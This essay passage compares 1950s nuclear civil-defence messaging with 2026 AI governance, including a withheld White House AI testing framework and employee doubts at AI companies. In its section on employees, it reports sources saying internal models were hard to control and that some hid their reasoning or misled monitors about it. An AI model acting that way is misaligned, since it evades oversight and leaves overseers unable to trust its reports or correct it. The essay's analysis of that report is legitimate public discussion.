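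The "strong president" message also depends entirely on trust in one man. People who already trust Trump may find it comforting, but it gives everyone else no reason to feel safer. It does at least spare households the burden that Eisenhower's policy put on them, because they don't have to do anything.

### The secret testing framework

While the President was calling the danger a hoax, his administration had a plan for examining powerful AI models before their release. The White House finalized this voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus wrote that Trump was loudly opposing regulation while regulating AI in secret.

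Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents on August 7 and then sued. By early September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) had reported allegations that the framework might be hiding corruption. Later that month the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little. The two sides then reached an agreement about the rest, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

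Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on October 30. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal advice.

Some of this secrecy could be justified. A company that knows exactly how the government will test its model can train the model to pass, and a description of the tests might show an adversary which dangerous abilities to look for. Officials also give franker advice if they don't expect it to be published. But Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. Disclosing the legal authority seems unlikely to help a model cheat on the tests.

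The result looks like the fallout story of 1954 on a smaller scale. The government did not describe its policy, so its critics did, and they assumed the worst. The allegations of corruption may be baseless, but the administration could answer them much more easily if it had published even a summary. No survey shows that the secrecy has made the wider public less trusting, and most people have probably never heard of the framework.

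The government's testers face a separate credibility problem. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI safety were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which raised concerns about their independence. The BBC had similar informal contacts with ministers after 1955, which later made it hard to believe that it had dropped *The War Game* on its own. If the center declares a model safe, people may likewise wonder whether its scientists or the White House reached that conclusion. That would be a pity, because a trusted tester is one of the few things that could reassure people who cannot judge a model for themselves.

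### Employees who doubt their own models

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with the danger.

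This is the closest parallel to Eisenhower's private doubts, but there are two important differences. The doubts about AI came out while people could still act on them, since the models were unreleased. The companies' leaders had also been saying something similar in public, whereas Eisenhower never told Americans in the 1950s that survivors would be digging themselves out of ashes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promoted his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

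The gap at the AI companies is mainly between what their leaders say and what the companies do. A company that warns of disaster but keeps training stronger models gives people reason to suspect that it doesn't mean the warning. The company may be sincere and still believe that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Truman's and Eisenhower's governments reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb, and the reasoning may be correct. But the public can't easily tell whether such a company is sincere. Delays are better evidence than statements because they cost money. Anthropic told Mills that it had put off the first stage of training a recent model to improve security, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

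The story is good evidence that some employees have serious doubts, but weaker evidence of how many do. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but a small part of the staff of two large companies, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The companies could find out how many share these doubts by surveying their staff anonymously, and they could publish the results.

Some insiders would prefer to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That could protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Outsiders would also learn about the most dangerous systems only from the companies that built them, or from employees willing to talk.
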